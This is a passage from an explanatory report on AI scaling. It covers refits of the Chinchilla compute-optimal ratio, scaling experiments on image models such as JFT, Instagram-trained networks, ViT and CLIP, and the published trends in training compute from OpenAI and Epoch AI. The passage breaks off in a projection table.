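Later work has mostly supported the equal-growth rule but found more faults in the methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the network dimensions listed beside them. They refitted the formula with three different counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with all three.

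This is less independent than it sounds, because they used the points that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the graph. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) relies on the same points, since DeepMind never released the runs behind them. New experiments are better evidence. Porian and colleagues fitted a rule only to their own runs, and for Chinchilla's compute it predicts a best model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the newer Farseer runs also support a best model size that grows as the square root of compute.

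The parabola method is also biased, because the valleys are slightly lopsided and the lowest point of a fitted parabola falls to one side of the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to runs that Meta had published for its Llama 3 models. The resulting token count was about 60 per cent higher than the one from a direct fit of the formula, an error that would have wasted 6.5 per cent of the compute for the largest model.

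Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) at Meta raise a more basic objection in *Skaling*. The formula adds one penalty for size and another for text, so it assumes that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the formula predicts, and that its errors reach several per cent when a model has far too much or too little text for its size. Adding one exponent to link the two terms cut the error on runs far outside the fitted range from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on Meta's own data, but made little difference on the Farseer runs. GPT-3, with 1.7 tokens per parameter, had far too little text for its size, so the example above uses the formula where it is least reliable.

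The exact ratio at large scale is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit allows 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that such fits are fragile and that researchers often leave out details needed to reproduce them.

### What outsiders could no longer read from a parameter count

Before Chinchilla, a dense model's parameter count was a fair guide to its training compute, because most developers used similar amounts of text. The table lists the models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, with compute calculated using the 6ND rule. Gopher's compute is based on 325 billion tokens, as in the earlier compute figure, though Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the token count to 300 billion.

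| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10^23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.5 |
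| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 |

Chinchilla has the fewest parameters of these models but the second-highest training compute. The other models rank in the same order by parameters as by compute. An outsider who knew only that Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and assumed the usual 300 billion training tokens, would have estimated its compute at about a fifth of the true figure.

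Outsiders could now assume instead that a developer had trained a dense model on 20 tokens per parameter. D is then 20N, and the 6ND rule becomes 120 × N², so compute rises with the square of the parameter count. But outsiders still had to guess which approach the developer had used. For an undescribed model of 175 billion parameters, the earlier practice implies 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the new rule 3.7 × 10^24, almost 12 times as much. The token count had become the more important number, and it can't be determined from a model's weights.

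Compute was also a less reliable guide to capability than it had seemed. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU with almost the same training compute, so a laboratory could make visible progress without more compute, and with a model that had a modest number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would be the best choice only with more than 200 times Gopher's compute and about 21 trillion tokens of text. In May 2022 Branwen predicted in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that the parameter counts of dense models would stop growing.

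The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was only a guide for developers who wanted the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one on far more text. Czech and colleagues note that the largest models are still often close to the compute-optimal ratio, while developers deliberately train smaller ones well above it. By the figures in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. That works out at 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than was used to train Gopher, which had 35 times as many parameters.

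## Experiments on image models

Before 2022, most of the leading image models learned to predict words that a person or a program had attached to each picture. Language models need no such labels, because the text itself shows which word came next. The scale of a model trained on labelled pictures depends on how many its developer has, as well as on model size and training compute. From 2017, the largest published experiments used picture collections that only Google or Facebook (now Meta) could use, so outsiders could not check the resulting curves.

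### How vision researchers measure scale

The standard test is ImageNet, a public collection of 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories. A model's error is the share of test photographs it misclassifies on its first guess.

In large experiments, developers first pre-train the model on a collection of images much larger than ImageNet, then measure how well it transfers to ImageNet or another task. Fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the new task, while a linear probe freezes the network and trains only a simple classifier on its output. The probe often shows the effect of pre-training more clearly, because fine-tuning on a million new examples can hide differences between models. A harder version of the probe uses only ten examples per category.

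An image model can do worse on its pre-training task and still transfer better to a new one. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues found in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) that a strong penalty on large parameter values in the final layer made models worse at predicting the labels they were trained on and better at ImageNet. This is why the vision curves usually show error on a new task, while the language curves show loss on more text of the same kind.

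### Google's 300 million images and Facebook's hashtags

By 2017 researchers had spent five years training bigger networks on the same million ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 300 times as many images, using JFT-300M, a dataset drawn from the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm had used web pages and user feedback to assign the images 375 million labels from 18,291 categories. About 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, including some that confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses.

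Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then tested each version on finding objects in photographs. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

score ≈ a + b × log(n)

"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (Sun et al., 2017) reported that each tenfold increase in pre-training images, up to 300 million, added about the same number of points to object detection scores. Pre-training on all 300 million images raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent. Larger networks gained more from the extra images. An earlier study of 100 million Flickr photographs had found that the gains levelled off, and Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because it used smaller networks.

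The run took two months on 50 GPUs and covered the images four times, less than half the planned schedule. Many universities could have obtained that many GPUs, but not the images.

The following year Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained networks on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs, with the users' hashtags as labels. Hashtags are weak labels because users leave out much of what a picture shows and add tags such as #repost that describe nothing in it, as *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out. Even so, the best network reached 85.4 per cent on ImageNet, while networks trained on ImageNet alone got no higher than about 80. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced a quarter of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by only about two points.

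Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, and more steeply for larger networks. The gains weakened between one billion and 3.5 billion images, even on tests where accuracy was far below its maximum.

The number of images was also a poor measure of their usefulness. A linear probe scored 83.3 per cent on ImageNet after pre-training on 940 million images with hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories, and 83.6 per cent after pre-training on 3.5 billion images with a broader set of hashtags. Nearly four times the data raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points because the smaller set suited the test better.

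Mahajan and colleagues published enough detail to estimate the compute they used. The network they trained on all 3.5 billion images needed 36 billion multiply-adds per image for the forward pass and processed each image about twice. Including the backward pass, training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 200 times as much two years later.

### A power law with a floor

A logarithmic gain cannot go on for ever, because accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent, and a pure power law has to flatten eventually too. In October 2020 OpenAI researchers added a constant to the power law to allow for this. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this formula:

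loss = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is model size or training compute, and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became.

The experiments treated images like text, listing their colour values row by row and training a Transformer to predict each value from the ones before it. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 tokens. The researchers used about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The table gives some of their fits for training compute. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how much more compute would halve the distance to the floor.

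| Data | Floor | Exponent | Compute to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Video, compressed | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times |

Tiny images were simple enough that models with about a billion parameters came close to the lowest loss any model could reach. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not find such a limit, even with GPT-3's results.

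Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32-pixel image models to classify ImageNet pictures. The classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, well past the point where the loss on predicting pixels had begun to level off. The last small improvements in loss apparently reflected much of what the classifier needed. An outsider who saw only the loss curve flatten might have wrongly concluded that larger models were no longer worth training.

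They also found that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute for every kind of data, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found for language. This agreement is weaker evidence for spending extra compute on larger models than it seemed in 2020, because many of the same people worked on both studies and again left the embedding table out of the parameter count, which had distorted the language result.

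The study also hinted at OpenAI's plans. It included models that produced images from captions, and two of the study's advisers, Alec Radford and Aditya Ramesh, co-wrote the paper on CLIP, the image-text model OpenAI published in early 2021.

### Vision transformers and the two flat ends

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Google researchers adapted the Transformer to images by cutting each picture into square patches and treating them as tokens. They compared these vision transformers with older networks after pre-training both on JFT-300M. The transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute to reach the same accuracy, and their results had not levelled off at the largest size tried.

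Zhai and colleagues extended the experiment to models with 5 million to nearly 2 billion parameters and datasets of 1 million to 3 billion images. Most of the images came from JFT-3B, a larger version of Google's collection. The table, taken from their detailed results, shows ImageNet accuracy with ten examples per category, at the best training length for each combination of model and dataset size.

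| Model size | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million parameters | 51.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| 86 million | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| 303 million | 72.2% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from a hundred times as many images, while the largest of the three gained nine points. With only 30 million images, the two larger models performed almost equally well. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) cites the study as showing that data is still the limiting factor at billions of images, which is a fair reading only for large models.

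For the best models at each level of compute, Zhai and colleagues fitted a formula for the error E:

E = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

C is training compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve follows a power law for more than two orders of magnitude in the middle. At the high end it flattens towards c, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant d corrects the low end, where a pure power law predicts an ever larger error as compute approaches zero. Actual error stays bounded because a useless model can still get some answers right by always guessing the most common category. This low-end departure from the power law comes from how error is measured, so only the high end matters for forecasts.

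Zhai and colleagues' largest model, ViT-G/14, had 1.8 billion parameters and reached 90.45 per cent on ImageNet after fine-tuning, a record at the time, but its performance had begun to fall behind the power law. On a version of the test with corrected labels it scored 90.81 per cent, compared with 90.72 for a much smaller model from the year before. They took this as a sign that ImageNet was probably close to saturation. On ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, ViT-G/14 scored only 70.5 per cent, about two points behind CLIP, so object recognition still had plenty of room to improve.

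According to the published tables, ViT-G/14 needed 965 billion operations per image in the forward pass and was trained on about 20 billion images, counting repeats. Tripling the forward-pass total to include the backward pass gives an estimate of 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the total for GPT-3, which came out a year earlier.

### Private data and a public check

The JFT dataset was internal to Google. Anyone could view Instagram photographs, but *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that researchers could not scrape them. Mahajan and colleagues admitted that nobody else could replicate their results.

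Besides the problem of replication, outsiders could not tell how much of a good score came from scale. When Zhai and colleagues replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B and changed nothing else, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one point. The gain appeared before the model had made one full pass through the smaller dataset, so a shortage of new images could not fully explain it. The improvement came from changing the data, but an outsider comparing the two models would naturally have credited scale.

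Zhai and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-21k, a public set of up to 13 million images, and the same formula fitted. The repeat supports the formula, but covers less than half a per cent of the range of data in the main study.

In December 2022, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues published a much larger public test, *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They trained CLIP-type models on data from LAION, a group that publishes large sets of web images with their captions. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so it can classify a photograph without training examples by checking which category name fits it best. They varied model size, the number of image-text pairs in the dataset (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the number processed in training (3, 13 or 34 billion, counting repeats). They used up to 1,520 GPUs, mostly on a German public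 supercomputer, and released the code and the models.

"Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning" reports power laws fitted to the OpenCLIP models trained for the study and to three models that OpenAI had trained on its private dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. The table shows how much each fitted exponent implies error would fall with ten times the compute.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
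|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 31% | 22% |
| Classifying altered or unusual versions | 42% | 26% |
| Matching images and captions, MS-COCO | 11% | 17% |
| Matching images and captions, Flickr30K | 21% | 35% |

The two sets of models had the same designs and similar training methods, but OpenAI's improved faster at classification and LAION's at matching. Cherti and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the difference. OpenAI may have collected images that resembled ImageNet's, while LAION had used one of OpenAI's models to select the pairs whose captions fitted best. The slopes for OpenAI's models are rough because there were only three models to fit, but the direction of the difference is consistent across all four tests. The exponent changed with the training data, which companies usually keep secret. This weakens the hope, raised by Baidu's experiments,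 that outsiders might be able to apply a public curve to a private model.

Cherti and colleagues also predicted that a larger model, trained on 68 billion pairs counting repeats, would reach 81.9 per cent on ImageNet. Google's best models of this type already scored about 85 or 86 per cent. Those models were bigger, but they had also learned from JFT labels, and researchers had found a matching JFT category for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers could not tell from the public curve how much of the difference came from size and how much from the labels.

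### Smaller and steadier than language

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI compared the sizes of published models from several fields in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. They found that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, then by another five in the next four years. Vision models grew more steadily, by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2022. The data contained no vision model above 70 billion parameters, although a cluster of language models had appeared above that size after GPT-3. In February 2023, Google announced a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, gave the previous record for a dense vision transformer as 4 billion.

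An outsider comparing GPT-3 and ViT-G/14 by parameter count would have badly underestimated the training compute used for the image model. GPT-3 had 95 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. ViT-G/14 processed about 5 trillion image patches, or about 2,800 per parameter, while GPT-3 processed fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Parameter counts can overstate how much computation it took to train a sparse model. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes a Google model with 14.7 billion parameters that took 16,800 core-days to train on Google's TPU chips. The previous ImageNet record-holder had about half a billion parameters and took 22,500 core-days.

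Flattening ImageNet scores may help explain the steadier growth of vision models. A developer who doubled the size of a vision model in 2021 could expect to gain a fraction of a point on ImageNet, the best-known test, while a larger language model improved on many tests at once. The need for labels probably also slowed growth, since vision developers had to find pictures with some description attached, while language developers could collect more web pages.

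### What outsiders could infer about industrial models

Outsiders could estimate the compute used to train a vision model fairly well when its developer published the operations per image and the number of images processed during training. They could also track the growth of Google's image collection because the company put its size in the name. JFT-300M appeared in 2017 and JFT-3B in 2021, and Cherti and colleagues list a later Google model trained with JFT-5B. Outsiders could tell from the names that Google was still investing in labelled images, but not what it did with them outside research.

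The curves were less useful for judging a rival's next model. They showed that larger models would keep improving given enough data, but each curve's height and slope depended on images that outsiders could not inspect. The papers also described only research projects, and a company could improve the image recognition in its products without telling anyone.

### Later revisions

The first large correction, like the one for language, was that many earlier vision transformers had been larger than they needed to be for their training compute. Zhai and colleagues had advised training a larger model for fewer steps when there was enough data. *Getting ViT in Shape* (Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), also from Google, examined the shape of the network as well as its size. It varied the depth, the width and the size of the inner layers that process each patch, and found that the inner layers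 should grow fastest with compute and the width slowest. A model built this way, with 400 million parameters, reached 90.3 per cent on ImageNet. It beat a model 2.5 times its size trained with the same compute, and came close to ViT-G/14.

Researchers have since applied the newer methods to other kinds of image model. *Chimera* (2026) uses the three estimates from the Chinchilla study for models that generate images and video, and also optimises the mixture of the two. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) fits scaling laws to a series of models that take both images and text. Those laws predicted the caption loss of separately trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to within 1.6 per cent on average, although the training settings differed somewhat.

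The flattening now seems partly due to how researchers trained and tested their models. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images, some with captions, as in CLIP, and some with the images alone, then tested them on answering questions about images. The caption-trained models mostly stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models were still improving at 7 billion and did better on average from 5 billion. The gains were much smaller on older tests such as ImageNet, so anyone following only those scores would have missed most of the improvement.

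## Estimates of training compute compiled from published papers

To track the growth of training runs, researchers collected compute estimates from many papers, plotted them against publication date and fitted a line. OpenAI did this in 2018 and concluded that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022 Epoch AI, using data on many more systems, estimated a doubling time of about ten months for the largest models. Over three years, OpenAI's rate multiplies compute by about 1,500 and Epoch AI's by about 12.

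### Counting operations or counting chips

An operation count estimates training compute from a description of the network and the number of examples it processed. The 6ND rule is the version of this method for dense language models.

The hardware method ignores the network and starts from the machines that trained it:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

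Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do each second, and utilization is the share of that speed a run reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI thought large language model runs before 2021 were unlikely to exceed 50 per cent utilization.

Google published all four figures for LaMDA, its 137-billion-parameter model for conversation. They appear in *LaMDA* (2022), in a passage on the carbon footprint of training: 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, 57.7 days, a peak of 123 trillion operations per second, and utilization of 56.5 per cent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

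1,024 × (57.7 × 86,400) × (123 × 10^12) × 0.565 = 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP

The operation count gives a much lower estimate for LaMDA, 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, using the 6ND rule and the 168 billion training tokens listed by Hoffmann and colleagues. That is less than half of GPT-3's compute, whereas the hardware method puts LaMDA slightly above GPT-3. The two methods would agree if LaMDA had processed about 430 billion tokens. The token count is probably wrong, because Google measured its own machines, while DeepMind's researchers were summarising another team's model.

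Estimates from operation counts and from GPU time don't usually differ this much. OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" calculates both for several models. Its GPU-time estimates assume 33 per cent utilization for most models, based on OpenAI's own experience, and 50 per cent for Deep Speech 2.

| System | Operation count (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware method (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
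| Seq2Seq, translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG, image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2, speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search, automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap in the table is a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI made the same comparison for a few models and found gaps of at most a factor of 1.7.

Utilization is the weakest input, because few papers report it and it varies with the chip. When Patterson and colleagues trained the same Transformer on two kinds of chip, it ran at 35 per cent of peak speed on Nvidia's P100 and 63 per cent on Google's TPU v2. An estimate that assumed 33 per cent would have been nearly right for the Nvidia run but only about half the true figure for the Google run. The same assumption would have put LaMDA at 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, below GPT-3. Epoch AI often assumed 10 per cent when it built its dataset, but its current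 guide gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

Some papers omit even more. For Image GPT, a model that generates pictures, OpenAI gave only the total chip time, about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100. Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, with which the chip can reach 125 trillion operations per second. That gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Guessing the wrong number format can change such an estimate by a factor of four. If a paper did not name the chip, Epoch AI used the average speed of the chips in other papers from the same year.

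Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations when a paper gives enough detail. This method can also fail, as it did for LaMDA, and the developer's own hardware figures are sometimes better.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

"AI and Compute" covered about 15 systems. OpenAI chose fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough information to estimate it. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and checked most of the figures with the researchers.

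From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the first version of this estimate, 3.5 months, which early critics also used. If compute had doubled every 18 months, the rate often associated with Moore's law, it would have grown 12-fold over the same period.

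Faster chips explained only part of the growth. OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large results of 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. After that, very large batches, automated network search and Google's TPUs allowed much bigger runs. OpenAI expected the trend to continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. It also wrote that other applications on AlphaGo Zero's scale "may already be happening in a production context", so it did not assume its chart included the largest runs.

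Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post on the AI Impacts website, estimated when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute for the largest experiments grew tenfold in about a year, while the price of a unit of compute took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including earlier experiments, and supposed that a government might spend 1 per cent of American GDP, or $200 billion, the same share that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that limit in five to six years. A private company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper special-purpose chips might add three or four years to either estimate.

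Carey's formula for combining the two rates is slightly wrong, and the correct figure for the government case is 4.5 to 5.5 years. The error hardly matters, because the inputs are rough and Carey presented the dates as upper limits. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware technology. By Carey's figures, private companies would have dropped out of the trend before then.

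The 3.4-month doubling trend broke almost immediately. At that rate, the largest run should have grown about 550-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but GPT-3 used only about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, far below Carey's ceilings, so developers had fallen behind the trend long before they ran out of money. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* later projected that the most expensive run would not pass $233 billion until 2040, with a 90 per cent interval from 2033 to 2062.

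Carey accepted that faster growth in compute could bring powerful systems sooner. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, thought it more naturally suggested that progress would slow down soon, at a disappointing level. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of it had produced less improvement than they thought. The faster growth was also less sustainable. Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, observers treat fast-rising research spending as bad news about future progress.

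Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but the expected disappointment did not follow, at least in language. OpenAI's GPT-3 had much broader abilities than AlphaGo Zero and used a similar amount of training compute. Garfinkel's argument depends on compute bringing the same return in every kind of system, but the largest systems on OpenAI's chart played board games or searched for network designs, and their results were a poor guide to what the same compute would do for a model trained on text.

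### Epoch AI's three eras

In February 2022 Epoch AI published estimates for 123 systems, going back to the 1950s. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, which could mean more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major improvement on earlier results, or use in an important setting. The researchers divided the history into three trends. The last column below is calculated from the doubling times.

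| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 times |

Training compute at first grew at a rate close to Moore's law. Growth sped up around 2010, when researchers were already training neural networks on GPUs. In late 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo began a separate group of systems from large companies, which used about a hundred times as much compute as other systems. Compute for this group grew more slowly.

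The intervals allow for errors in the individual estimates. Epoch AI thought most of these were accurate to within a factor of two, so it repeated the fit 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two.

Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of about six months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4 months. Its online summary noted that it had about ten times as much data, but a direct test in an appendix to the 2022 paper showed that sample size was not the reason for the slower growth. Over OpenAI's own period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, training compute for Epoch AI's 31 systems doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. From then to February 2022, it doubled every 4.5 months across 62 systems. Yet a single trend line fitted to the whole decade gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either period.

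The fitted line for the earlier period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, but the line for the later period starts at about 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. A few very large systems had pulled up the end of the earlier line, while the typical notable model of 2018 used far less compute. OpenAI's measurement was accurate for the years it covered, but that period ended at a peak in training compute.

Epoch AI considered two explanations: either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or a group of flagship projects had split off in late 2015 and OpenAI had combined them with other systems. Epoch AI preferred the second explanation because it fitted developments after 2017 better and because companies had suddenly started to spend far more on a few projects. However, the researchers said they were not confident in the distinction. They had picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chosen a statistical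 threshold that matched. Loosening the threshold enough to admit 60 per cent more systems lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The finding of slower growth among the largest systems therefore depended little on where they drew the boundary, but it did depend on a small number of models.

They offered four possible reasons why growth in training compute for the largest models seemed to have slowed. A global chip shortage had begun in 2020, and by 2021 GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price. Splitting a network across thousands of chips required specialist engineers. Budgets might have reached a limit. And companies might have trained larger models without publishing anything about them, in which case growth had slowed less than it seemed.

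### The parameter gap

Villalobos and colleagues counted parameters instead of compute. This let them include more models, 238 in all, because a paper that does not state a model's size usually describes the network well enough for a reader to calculate it. A single trend line fitted to all the models from 2018 to 2022 shows parameter counts doubling every 4.2 months. But the models fell into two clusters, with almost none between 20 and 70 billion parameters, and the single line mostly measures the jump between them. The 102 models below the gap doubled in size every eight months, and the 27 above it showed no growth.

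Derek Jones had pointed out this gap earlier. To test whether it arose by chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model size grows exponentially with random scatter, and simulated the dataset 10,000 times. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone, it was 2 per cent. The second figure is more relevant because the gap lies mostly among language models, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because researchers had noticed the gap before anyone tested for it.

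They considered five explanations:

- **Special computers.** Jones suggested that above about 50 billion parameters it becomes cheaper to use purpose-built machines than rented ones. Most models on both sides of the gap had run on chips that anyone could rent, so Villalobos and colleagues rejected this.
- **Memory limits in training.** One GPU of the time could hold only 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and one machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could hold about 20 billion. Going further meant splitting the model between machines over a slower network, which took a lot of new engineering. A developer who had paid for that had little reason to stop at 30 billion.
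- **Memory limits in use.** A single GPU can run a finished model of 20 billion parameters but not one of 40 billion. EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Other groups with similar aims released models that needed many GPUs.
- **Unequal access to compute.** Universities cannot afford large models, but this does not explain why large companies had published models on both sides of the gap and none inside it.
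- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model. A developer who wanted to beat it at generating text had to go bigger or find a better method, and one who did not want to compete could stay small.

Villalobos and colleagues favoured two explanations for the gap in model sizes, the memory limit in training and competition with GPT-3, and thought the evidence for competition was better. Most models above the gap had set records in generating English or Chinese text, while those below it usually had a different focus, such as Arabic text or a new training technique. The developers they wrote to had not mentioned the memory limit as a major consideration. However, the 2013 word model Word2Vec was an earlier tenfold jump in size and left no gap, which weakens the competition explanation.

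Part of the gap probably comes from how the dataset was compiled. New papers had not had time to collect 1,000 citations, so a recent model usually qualified by setting a record. A dense model of 40 billion parameters, trained in the usual way in 2021, would have performed worse than GPT-3 and been left out. Villalobos and colleagues excluded a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained because it did not meet the criteria. They also counted only the largest model in each paper, which excluded a 39-billion version of Naver's HyperCLOVA and a 62-billion version of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of April 2022. They looked for other models in the range and found few, so the criteria do not fully explain the gap. But an outsider who concluded from it that nobody was training models of that size would have been wrong about at least one leading laboratory.

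### Runs that never enter the dataset

A compute dataset can only include a model if someone has published enough to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that its sample favours academic publications over closed commercial systems, and that some papers omit essential details such as training time. The researchers also had to judge subjectively which models from 2020 onwards were important.

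Because of these omissions, the largest run in the dataset at any date is a lower bound on the largest run anyone had finished, apart from errors in the estimate itself. The fitted line also depends on how many smaller models the compilers include, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Epoch AI expected that adding recent papers with few citations would lower the line and make it steeper.

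Epoch AI plotted each system at its publication date rather than when its training ended. If compute at the top grows fourfold a year and developers wait a year to publish, the newest point on the chart shows about a quarter of the compute used in the largest run just finished. A steady delay does not change the slope, so the estimated growth rate can be right while the estimated current level is far too low. A growing delay would also make the curve appear to flatten.

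The newest part of the curve was therefore the least useful to outsiders, though it was the part they most wanted to understand. In February 2022, the flattening at the top could have meant that developers had slowed down or that they had become slower to publish, and outsiders could not tell which from the dataset.

### How later data changed the picture for 2020 to 2022

Two years later, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for the period since 2010, up from 98. *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, close to the earlier figure for models in general. The growth estimate for the largest models changed much more, from 2.3 times a year for large-scale models between 2016 and 2022 in the 2022 analysis to 4.2 times a year for frontier models after about 2018 in the 2024 one.

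Epoch AI's new estimate differed from its earlier one in three ways. It counted a model as frontier if the model was among the ten largest by compute when it came out, instead of using a statistical threshold. Its data ran to May 2024 and so included the much larger models of 2023. It also left out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute had gone to simulating games. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI could not say exactly when the slowdown began or what caused it, but suggested that runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take time to build.

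Guesses about the size of the next model depended a good deal on the growth rate used. The table shows the training compute projected by each published rate, starting from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and ending in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

| Rate | Largest run expected by March 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
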